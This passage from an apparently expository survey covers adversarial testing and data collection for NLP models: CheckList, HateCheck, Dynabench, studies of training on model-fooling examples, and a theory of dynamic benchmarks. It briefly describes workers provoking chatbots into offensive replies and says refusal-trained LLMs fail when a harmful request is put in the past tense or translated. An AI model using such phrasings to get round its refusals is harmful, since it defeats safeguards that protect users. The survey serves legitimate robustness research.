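Invariance and directional tests can also raise false alarms, because an automatic edit may change the meaning of a text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules for tests of this type from earlier work. They applied 36 to GPT-4 and two open models in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18% on average. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real, which would bring the true failure rate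 to around 11%. As in Adversarial NLI, counting unchecked failures overstates how often models fail.

### The tests on later models

CheckList remained difficult for larger models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters to detect duplicate questions, then ran 53 CheckList tests on them. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but all of them scored below 95% on more than half of the CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off.

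Small and mid-sized open models also continued to struggle with HateCheck's harmless cases. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of statements that quote hate speech to condemn it. In one set of results from *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a suite for Southeast Asian languages, nine fine-tuned open models recognised nearly all the hateful cases but were right on only 25% to 63% of harmless swearing. The swearing scores are all close to multiples of one eighth, so that test may have had as few as eight cases.

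The strongest commercial models now pass almost all of HateCheck. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave ten models the suite's definition of hate speech and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless cases. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974, while a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 0.483. Perspective's 2020 results correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.70. Paschalides and colleagues could not rule out that the best models had seen HateCheck's cases in training.

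The same two GPT models scored lower, 0.897 and 0.858, on a set of texts that people had written over four rounds to fool hate speech classifiers. That set uses a different definition of hate and has its own labelling errors, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to the difference in method alone.

Invariance tests have lasted better as a technique because testers can apply them to any new task. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that swapping letters in 100 school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, by then an old model, from 90% to 70%. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies the idea to ten frontier models working as agents, pairing each task with versions in which one thing goes wrong during the work. It reports that models with identical scores on the original tasks can differ widely on the altered ones.

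## Dynabench, a shared platform for fooling models

Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* each built their own software for putting writers in front of a live model, and each produced a fixed dataset. Fixed datasets get easier as models improve, as the questions written against BiDAF had begun to do. In September 2020, Facebook AI Research opened Dynabench, a website where people could keep trying to fool models indefinitely, on several tasks. Its team included members of both earlier projects.

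### A benchmark with no final version

Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), argued that researchers should judge a model by how often it errs when people try to fool it. It compared this to an oral exam, in which the examiner can ask unexpected follow-up questions, whereas a student can pass a written exam by memorising facts. Once new models could handle most of the examples that had fooled the old ones, a new round would begin, with people trying to fool the new models.

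The post's promise that this process "cannot saturate" is true only in the sense that another round is always possible. The test set from any one round can still saturate, and a new round needs writers, checkers and money to pay them.

Kiela and colleagues set out the full proposal for Dynabench in April 2021. They were more interested in a model's worst case than its average case, because a system in a critical role has to cope with the worst. They also wanted expert linguists to write more of the examples. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), fewer than one in ten of the crowd workers' examples were verified model errors, and Kiela and colleagues expected experts to do much better.

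### The writer's screen

As in ANLI, the writer composes an example for a target label and immediately sees the model's probabilities. The launch post illustrates the sentiment task with a glowing restaurant review, which says that the tacos are "to die for" and that "it stinks" that the customer can't return soon. A model that reacts to "die" and "stinks" may label the review negative.

An "inspect model" function showed how much each word contributed to the model's answer, so writers could see which words to change. Writers could comment on both failed and successful attempts, and other people checked the examples that fooled the model. Anyone could volunteer, and researchers could also connect paid workers from Mechanical Turk to the system.

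### Four tasks and their error rates

Two of the first four tasks continued earlier projects. Natural language inference took over ANLI's three rounds and began a fourth, in which writers faced two models of different designs. Question answering took over the questions from *Beat the AI* and began a second round against a RoBERTa model that had trained on them. Sentiment analysis and hate speech detection were new. Kiela and colleagues reported these figures:

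| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They concluded that language processing was far from solved. But the figure for natural language inference is three and a half times the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported for ANLI, the source of nearly all the examples in that row.

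The two rates probably differ because they cover different examples. Both papers define the rate as confirmed model errors divided by all examples. ANLI has 169,265 examples, so the fourth round had added only 1,029. Even if all of those had fooled the model, the rate over all four rounds would be about 10%.

Kiela and colleagues do not state which rounds the rates cover, but the published figure fits the fourth round alone, since 342 errors in 1,029 examples is 33.24%. The figure for question answering similarly fits the second round alone. The first round had 36,000 questions, which leaves 406 for the second, and 137 errors in 406 is 33.74%. An arbitrary percentage would match a whole number of errors this closely about one time in ten for 1,029 examples and one time in 25 for 406, so the two matches are unlikely to both be coincidences.

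If this reading is right, the first two rates are based on fewer than 500 errors from rounds that had barely begun. The adversary and the passages had changed since ANLI's third round, and perhaps the writers too, so the rates do not show that models had become easier to fool since then.

### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used 20 trained annotators instead of crowd workers for the hate speech task. The subject required training and attention to the annotators' welfare, which limited how many people the team could hire. The annotators worked flexible hours over four months for £16 an hour. They wrote hateful entries, meaning abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion or gender, and harmless entries that a model might mistake for hate.

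| Round | How annotators found their material | Entries | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | A list of 22 known weaknesses of such models | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts, substantially altered | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with one target group per annotator | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets, and more than half of the first round's entries fooled it. After each round, the researchers trained a new RoBERTa model on all the data so far.

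From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the label of an existing entry. An annotator might change the target of an insult from a minority to "the local council", or turn an attack into its denial. The annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers, so half of the later data is not adversarial in the strict sense. This may be why the error rate over all 41,255 entries is 36.6% in *Learning from the Worst* and 43.90% in Dynabench's table. Leaving out the edits would probably raise the rate, but neither paper confirms that Kiela and colleagues did so.

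In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found. A model learns such patterns easily, so the researchers banned them. Other annotators wrote unrealistic sentences to fit the weakness they had been assigned. The model had also learned the annotators' styles, and its score dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on writing by people whose work was not in the training data. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators.

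Checkers agreed less as the entries became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. These figures count objections to an entry's realism or category of hate as well as to its label. Open threats fooled the models 18.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% for implicit hostility.

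The next table gives each target model's macro-F1 on the four test sets. The last row is for a model trained only on the second round's data.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target in round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
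| Round 2 data only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Training on the first round's entries doubled the score on that round's test set but did not improve it on the fourth round's. Scores improved broadly only with the second round's data. A model trained on just that round's roughly 8,000 training entries did as well on the last two test sets as a target model that had also trained on everything earlier. The second round introduced both the edited pairs and the list of weaknesses, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the live model. The later test sets also contain edited pairs, which favours models that trained on such pairs.

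The error rate did not fall between the third and fourth rounds. Vidgen and colleagues suggested that the rate understates the models' progress because the annotators were getting more skilful. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that the last two target models were about equally good.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first target model to about 94% for the last. The best model in HateCheck's original study had reached 77%. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is not fully independent, because their list of weaknesses largely overlaps with HateCheck's tests. Apart from capitalization and punctuation, 21 entries in their dataset were identical to HateCheck cases.

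### Editing a real sentence

In all such projects, people asked to invent many examples soon repeat themselves, as the annotators who reused sentence patterns did. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy on the sentiment task.

In their first round, they searched Yelp reviews for sentences that a RoBERTa model had probably misclassified, instead of asking people to write them. Half of the sample consisted of sentences from one-star reviews that the model classified as positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it classified as negative. Five people labelled each sentence, and the researchers trained a second model on the results.

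In the second round, Mechanical Turk workers tried to fool this new model on Dynabench. In small pilots, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others could edit a sentence from a real review. Nearly everyone in the second group used the review sentence, making slight changes or rewriting most of it. Their sentences were longer and used a wider vocabulary than those written from scratch, which made them more like the natural sentences from the first round.

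Workers who started with a blank screen relied on formulas. Many found they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and dozens of sentences follow this pattern. Potts and colleagues stopped having workers start from a blank screen and excluded the sentences written that way from the test set.

Part of the added variety comes from the original reviewers, since a worker who changes three words keeps the rest of the reviewer's words. The pilots therefore do not show that editing made the workers more inventive. Potts and colleagues also did not compare models trained on the two kinds of sentence.

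Workers fooled the second model about 19% of the time, although Dynabench's table gives 35.00% for the same number of sentences. Most of this gap probably comes from sentences that express mixed feelings. Checkers could choose "mixed" but the model could not, so its label could not match theirs when they did. Potts and colleagues did not count these cases as successes. Adding the 3,334 sentences that most checkers called mixed to the successes would bring the rate to about 36%.

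### Objections and the price of an example

Kiela and colleagues expected critics to say that people paid to fool a model would write language that nobody uses, and they called this "a real risk". In *Beat the AI*, models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones, which supported the concern. To address it, Kiela and colleagues proposed giving writers real sentences to edit, as in DynaSent, and mixing adversarial with ordinary data in both training and testing.

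A related danger is that progress goes in circles. If writers concentrate on the newest model's weaknesses, later models may lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues recommended keeping the old tests, as software engineers do, and scoring each model on every round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They also proposed using several model designs at once as the adversary, so that the data would not depend on one model.

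To account for models that did not yet exist, the Dynabench team assumed that a varied group of strong current models would fail in roughly the same places as future ones, but admitted that they had "no guarantees" of this. They also had no ready method for tasks in which a model writes free text, where no reference answer shows whether it was wrong. One option was to ask the person who wrote the input whether the output was good enough.

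On cost, they gave figures from the creators of the three main inference datasets:

| Dataset | Cost per example, including checking |
|---|---|
| SNLI | about $0.50 |
| MultiNLI | $0.64 |
| ANLI | about $1.00 |

The SNLI and MultiNLI figures apply only to the examples that other people checked, about 20,000 and 40,000 respectively. Adversarial examples cost more because many attempts fail and the successful ones need checking. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved. If the $1 figure is an average over everything ANLI's writers produced, each verified error cost about $10.50.

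They described the extra expense as a bet that a harder dataset would stay useful for longer. Based on price per example alone, ANLI would have to last about twice as long as SNLI, or a little over one and a half times as long as MultiNLI, to justify its higher cost. MultiNLI is the fairer comparison because it also draws on varied sources.

A changing benchmark also makes scores hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation researchers already accepted this problem, because their annual competition uses new texts each year and nobody compares a score from 2016 with one from 2014. They thereby conceded that published scores cannot measure progress from one round to the next. Measuring it requires running the old models on the new examples.

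### Dynaboard and its exchange rates

On 24 May 2021, Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* announced a system for testing models. Researchers upload the model itself instead of its answers, so the platform can test it on any dataset that appears later. All models run on the same virtual hardware, so researchers can also compare their speed and memory use.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, combined five measurements into one ranking score, the Dynascore. The measurements are performance on the task, speed, memory saved, fairness and robustness. Because these have different units, the researchers borrowed an idea from economics and estimated how much of each quality goes with one point of performance. They ranked the models by performance and, for each measurement M, compared neighbours in the ranking:

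rate(M) = average of |difference in M| / |difference in performance|

Dynascore = sum over all measurements of weight × M / rate(M)

If the rate for memory is half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. By default, performance has a weight of one half and the other four measurements have one eighth each, but users can change the weights. On the sentiment task, the simple classifier fastText ranked last under the default weights but third when the weight was divided among performance, speed and memory.

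The fairness and robustness scores are flawed because a system that gives every sentence the same label scores 100 on both. A program swaps names and pronouns to test fairness, or adds typing errors to test robustness, and a model scores well if its answers stay the same. On the sentiment task, a system that always gave the same label had a higher Dynascore than fastText (57.94 against 57.39), although fastText performed far better on the task itself (53.3 against 35.9).

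The ranking also left out the measure Dynabench had originally proposed, the models' error rate against live people, which Ma and colleagues hoped to add later. Until then, people could interact with the models and write new test sets, but the models' positions in the ranking depended on stored examples.

### More tasks and a workshop

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short file that specifies the model's inputs, its outputs and the scoring method. The software then generates the screens for writers and checkers. Facebook had promised to fund annotators for the first four tasks, but under the new system researchers had to find and pay their own.

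By then, the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection, 5,595 crowd workers had taken part, and it held 559,229 examples. New projects included work on questions about images and on hateful messages that use emoji. A translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the platform's leaderboard and model testing but collected no data there.

Researchers discussed the method at a workshop on 14 July 2022, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the proceedings as *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). One invited speaker, Sam Bowman, argued that the method is useful for training models and finding their faults but cannot produce a fair fixed benchmark. The workshop also held a competition on Dynabench, in which each team wrote 100 questions against a strong question answering model.

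Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, described their experience as one of the teams. Dynabench judged the model's answers by the 40% F1 rule from *Beat the AI*. The team gave "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" as the answer to a question about what a film producer was working on. The model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film, but the F1 score was about 80%, so the platform counted the answer as correct.

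The platform credited the team with 47 successes. The team's own count, made before anyone else had checked the questions, was 55, because Dynabench had missed ten, mainly because of the F1 rule, and two of the 47 were the team's mistakes. The rule can therefore miss a model's errors as well as report false ones. The team began to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers by asking for the "full location" of a story.

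The three team members had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, yet they needed nearly 30 hours of combined work for 45 undisputed successes, or about 40 minutes per success. Working alone was the fastest method, at just under 26 minutes per success. Workers on ANLI had averaged less than five minutes per verified error, though on a different task and against weaker models.

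Many of the successful questions were also unnatural. One began "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and the rest of it was even harder to follow. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought that questions in such datasets would become longer and stranger as models improved, because writers have few other ways to make a question hard when its answer must be a span of the passage. They suggested that platforms score questions for naturalness.

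MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware, later took over development of Dynabench. It formed a working group for the platform, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users, and planned to make the site easier to use and suitable for more kinds of benchmark. The group's first named project was DataPerf, a competition to build better datasets. Its announcement included no plans for further rounds of the original four tasks. It is unclear who was running Dynabench in 2026 or whether it was still collecting examples.

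## Whether training on model-fooling examples made better models

Each new round on Dynabench rested on the assumption that a model trained on the examples that fooled its predecessor would be a better model. Earlier projects had mostly shown this for tests built in the same way as the training data, leaving open whether such a model also does better on text that nobody wrote to fool it. Three studies examined this question between June 2021 and October 2022, and their results at first seem to conflict.

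### Writers assigned by chance

Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised trial, which *Beat the AI* had not done. They assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another pretrained network), or ordinary questions with no model present. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The project lasted seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilot studies.

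All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Writers earned a base of 75 cents for the five questions, and adversarial writers earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. Both adversaries were trained on about 23,100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and a question counted as fooling them under the 40% F1 rule from *Beat the AI*.

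The researchers then matched the questions passage by passage. Suppose that three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT. That passage then contributed three questions to each of three training sets:

- the "fooled" set received the three that had fooled BERT;
- the "random" set received three drawn by chance from the five adversarial questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT;
- the ordinary set received three drawn by chance from the five that the third group had written.

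The sets excluded passages on which nobody fooled BERT. Each set had about 11,300 training questions, and each passage contributed the same number to every set, so neither the topics nor the amount of data could explain a difference in results. The random set also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The same procedure with ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600 training questions each.

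Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set and tested them on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on twelve outside datasets from a 2019 competition. The table gives RoBERTa's mean exact-match scores when BERT was the adversary. It lists six of the twelve outside datasets, but the last row is the unweighted average of all twelve.

| Test | Fooled | Random | Ordinary |
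|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Average of the twelve outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

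RoBERTa scored 6.3, 10.2 and 9.1 points higher on the three adversarial tests when trained on the model-fooling examples instead of the ordinary ones. (The paper's text gives the middle gain as 9.3, which does not match its table.) Training on the model-fooling examples gave worse results than training on the ordinary ones on eleven of the twelve outside datasets.

The exception was DROP, itself an adversarial dataset, built around numerical reasoning. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of the questions that fooled the model and 18 of the random ones needed such reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because questions written against ELECTRA needed it no more often than ordinary ones and still raised RoBERTa's score on DROP.

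RoBERTa gained more than the other two models. When BERT trained on the questions that had fooled it, it gained 1.9 points on the *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa and 0.6 on those written against BERT, but lost 5.0 on those written against BiDAF. It also did worse on all twelve outside datasets than when it trained on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on seven of them. The choice of adversary also mattered. When RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA, it gained between 4.3 and 6.3 points on the adversarial tests, and its average loss on the outside datasets shrank from 5.9 points to 2.3.

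### Trying to fool a model, and succeeding

Training on the random set kept nearly all of RoBERTa's gains on the adversarial tests and came within 1.3 points of the ordinary set on the outside average. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that writing questions against a model may matter more than whether they fool it.

One likely reason is that the successful questions cover a narrower range. In the further 1,130 questions that each set had for validation, 50 of those that fooled BERT began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 of the ordinary ones. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT is therefore trained on about a third as many questions about when something happened. BERT was probably good at dates and names, and writers with a bonus at stake learned to avoid them. One successful question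 was "Where will the workers of the INX come from?", written for a passage about a new Indian stock exchange that mentions "other staff from the BSE". A writer of ordinary questions asked which company released a Pink Floyd album.

Faulty questions are another possible reason, since they are more common among a model's apparent errors and therefore in the fooled set. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty. The trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

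Mixing ordinary data with the fooled set restored performance on the dataset included in the mixture but not on others. RoBERTa scored 41.4 on the Natural Questions validation set after training on the fooled set alone, and 72.6 when the original 23,100 training questions were added, close to the 73.5 it scored with those questions alone. On the outside datasets, training on the original questions alone gave an average of 46.6, which fell to 42.2 with the fooled set added and rose to 47.0 with the random set and 47.7 with the ordinary one. In *Beat the AI*, too, mixing in ordinary data restored scores on SQuAD, which was part of the mixture.

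These comparisons give adversarial data an advantage because they match the number of questions, not the money spent. Writers earned twice as much for a successful adversarial question as for an ordinary one, and the researchers also paid for failed attempts.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The trial had only one round, against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that one round was too few. If the model learns from each round, writers have to keep finding new kinds of examples, which might eventually cover most of what the task demands. Adversarial NLI had stopped after three rounds, and a project of that size was too expensive to run for many more.

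They therefore shrank the task to ten paragraphs from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, on subjects including the physics of sound, yellow fever and a crooked baseball owner. Workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each one definitely followed. One group of workers had no model, a second faced a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and a third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses over 20 rounds of 550, with each round taking about a day.

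Other workers checked each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it only if three out of three or four out of five agreed on the label. That left 7,684 ordinary examples, 7,102 written against the fixed model, and 6,911 written against the updated one.

For the test set, three of the researchers wrote 680 examples about the same ten paragraphs, and five other specialists wrote 320, all without a model in the loop. The team dropped 21 that too many crowd workers had labelled differently. People answered the rest with 93.2% accuracy.

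Ordinary data gave the best results through the first four rounds. Its benefit then levelled off, while models trained on the adversarial examples kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the updated adversary was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the ordinary-data model. The model trained on examples written against the fixed adversary scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

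Examples from the last round suggest why. One paragraph states that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children and married Margaret Hastwell. A worker writing without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which also follows from the paragraph, but the model got it wrong. Hypotheses written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones, and their grammar became more complex from round to round. Grammatical complexity stayed about the same in the other two groups.

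The evidence that adversarial writing removed annotation artifacts is weaker. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data from the updated adversary. But the labels in the updated adversary's data were also better balanced. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about 58.5% on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated adversary's, so the classifier's lead over that baseline fell only from 16.9 points to 15.1. The fixed adversary's data was slightly better on this measure, as the classifier's lead there was 13.0 points.

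An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered it better value because adding more ordinary examples had stopped helping much. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a newer network that no writer had tried to fool. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the data from the updated adversary, which is 16% fewer errors.

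### What ten passages can show

By the end, the models had seen about 700 training examples for each passage, and every test question was about one of those passages. So the experiment is good evidence about how to cover a small, fixed subject thoroughly. Some of what the models learned may have been facts about Faraday's family and the yellow fever experiments.

Wallace and colleagues also tested the final models on HANS and on the mismatched half of MultiNLI, where the texts were new. The models from all three groups scored about the same as the starting model, which had seen none of the newly collected data, so twenty rounds of adversarial writing had not improved inference in general. The researchers hoped that a much larger project would extend the gain they had found on ten passages to language more broadly, but the results on new texts don't directly support that extrapolation.

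### A mathematical model of the rounds

A year later, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what repeated rounds can guarantee even when everyone involved does the job well. In the simplest version of their model, each round has three steps:

1. Model builders train a classifier on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of that data wrong.
2. Annotators find every input that the classifier gets wrong, out of all the inputs that matter.
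3. The organisers mix the original data with the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts, and this becomes the data for the next round.

The final system answers by majority vote of all the classifiers. Its "risk" is the share of all inputs it gets wrong. The argument below assumes that the original data represents all inputs fairly and that a perfect classifier exists, so zero risk is possible in principle.

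If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each new classifier would be right on everything in its training data, including all the examples its predecessors got wrong. No two classifiers would make the same error, so a majority vote of the three would always be right.

With a small ε above zero, some errors are shared. The first classifier gets at most ε of all inputs wrong. The second trains on data that is half original and half the first one's errors. To keep its total error within ε, it can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half. It therefore repeats at most 2ε of the first classifier's errors, and the two are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all inputs. The third trains on a mixture of three parts and can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second. The committee fails only where at least two of its members fail:

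risk of the committee ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

With ε at 1%, the committee is wrong on at most 0.11% of inputs, a ninefold improvement on a single classifier. The guarantee improves on a single classifier only if ε is below one eleventh, or about 9%. At 10%, for example, the bound is 11%.

### How progress can stall after three rounds

More rounds of data collection do not guarantee a substantially better model. Shirali and colleagues proved this by constructing a sequence of classifiers that follows all the rules of the process but never gets substantially better.

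Suppose ε is 10%, there are 800 equally common inputs, and every classifier gets 20 of them wrong. One of these errors, A, is the same every time, and the other 19 are inputs that no earlier classifier missed. Annotators report all 20 errors after each round, but A is only one twentieth of each report, so it never makes up more than 5% of the training data. A new classifier that misses A and 19 new inputs is wrong on 2.5% of the original data and 5% of each earlier set of errors. Both rates are below the 10% allowed.

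The pattern can continue for 20 rounds. After that, a classifier can repeat an old set of errors, because each set has little weight in a mixture of so many. The committee is right on every input except A, which all its members misclassify, so its risk stays at 1/800, or 0.125%, no matter how many rounds follow. In general, the construction leaves a risk of ε²/8. Three rounds bring the risk down to the order of ε², and later rounds may not reduce it further.

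The annotators in this example should be searching for the committee's only error, A. Instead, they are searching for the newest classifier's errors, and A is one of 20.

Shirali and colleagues propose a hierarchical design that corrects this. After three rounds, the organisers combine the three classifiers into a committee and ask annotators to find what it gets wrong. In the example, the committee is wrong only on A, so A becomes half of the next training data, and no classifier with an error allowance of 10% can get all of it wrong. Three rounds starting from this mixture produce a second committee. The organisers then add that committee's errors, and three more rounds produce a third. The final system is a majority vote of the three committees, which contain nine classifiers in all.

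Its risk is at most 543ε³. With ε at 1%, that is about 0.054%, half the bound for the simple design. Because the constant is so large, the new bound is better only when ε is below about 2%. Another construction shows that this design can also stall, at ε³/2, so adding a layer does not square the error again, as the researchers had hoped it would. The extra layer also triples the number of rounds.

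### Disputed labels and a simulation

Noisy labels make matters worse. Suppose that 10% of inputs have labels no better than coin tosses, and that a classifier is wrong on half of these and on another 1% of all inputs. Its errors amount to 6% of all inputs, and five sixths of them are on inputs with noisy labels. If the organisers mix these errors in equal parts with the original data, noisy inputs make up about 47% of the next round's data. Much of the next classifier's training is then on questions with no right answer. Checking labels, as Adversarial NLI did, should reduce the problem.

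To find out whether stalls occur outside a contrived example, Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds without annotators. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They trained one classifier and kept only the items it labelled correctly, so they knew that a perfect solution existed. Then they trained new classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the items earlier ones had mislabelled. They repeated the process 100 times on the photographs, with 25 rounds each time, and 50 times on the sentence pairs, with about 20 rounds each time.

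The committee's average risk did not reach zero in either case, and on the photographs, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The runs that ended worst resembled the construction with input A, in that when two classifiers shared an error, the committee usually made it too. This resemblance, measured in an early round, correlated with the final risk at 0.46 for the photographs and 0.68 for the sentence pairs.

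The simulation supports the idea that stalls happen naturally, but its networks had only about 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, while the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa have hundreds of millions. The first SNLI classifier correctly labeled only 68% of its own training data. Networks this small may stall in cases where a pretrained one would not.

### How far the three results agree

The trial and the 20-round experiment agree more than their main results suggest. Neither found that adversarial data helped on unrelated, non-adversarial datasets, apart from occasional exceptions in the trial. It usually hurt performance in question answering and made no difference in inference. The 26% reduction in errors appeared only on passages the models had trained on.

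The two studies also differ in the number of questions per passage. The trial's model-fooling set had about 11,300 questions on some 3,400 passages, or roughly three per passage, while the experiment ended with about 700 per passage. Ordinary data also did better in the experiment's first four rounds, when coverage was still sparse. The number of rounds is probably not the only reason the order later reversed, because examples collected against the fixed adversary also overtook the ordinary ones, even though that adversary was never updated between rounds.

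Label checking may account for some of the difference. Wallace and colleagues had several people check every example, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had a fifth of theirs checked. In theory, faulty labels will be concentrated among a model's apparent errors, which is consistent with the poor results from training on examples that fooled the model. But neither study varied the amount of checking, so this explanation is a guess.

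The theory is compatible with the experiment, in which models kept improving long after the third round, because it describes the worst case rather than what usually happens. It also concerns a committee of all the models so far, while the experiment tested a single model trained on all the data. And the best RoBERTa model was still wrong 15.6% of the time, which is above the 9% at which the three-round bound begins to guarantee anything. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off, with the best model nearly nine points below people on the test. The levelling off could be a stall of the kind Shirali and colleagues describe, or the limit of what RoBERTa could learn from those examples.

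Together, the three studies support adversarial data collection mainly when the subject is narrow and the budget allows many examples. They also give reasons to keep the examples that failed to fool the model and to check the labels of those that succeeded. Ordinary questions were the better choice for a small dataset meant to train models for varied text.

Adversarial training of current language models faces the same problem of coverage. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes the weakness of such training to small, finite datasets that cannot cover the variety of natural language. Models trained this way to refuse harmful requests can still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. But adversarial training does not always harm other abilities. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B scored higher on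 all four outside benchmarks after adversarial training, including a rise from 88.9% to 92.6% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. These results come from a single training run, and they compare the model with its earlier version, not with a copy that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

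## Language models begin to write the examples

In the 20-round experiment, an adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and errors become harder to find as models improve. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried to lower this cost by giving parts of the work to language models that could write fluent text. In the same years they also began to attack models that generate free text, though at first people still wrote all of these attacks.

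### People against systems that write

Dinan and colleagues had asked workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. Two members of that team then helped apply the method to chatbots. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to chat with a bot and provoke it into an offensive reply. They published a revised version in 2021 as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*.

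A full conversation had 14 messages, half of them from the worker. The worker marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels. The project produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive. A third of those came from the bots, so roughly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive.

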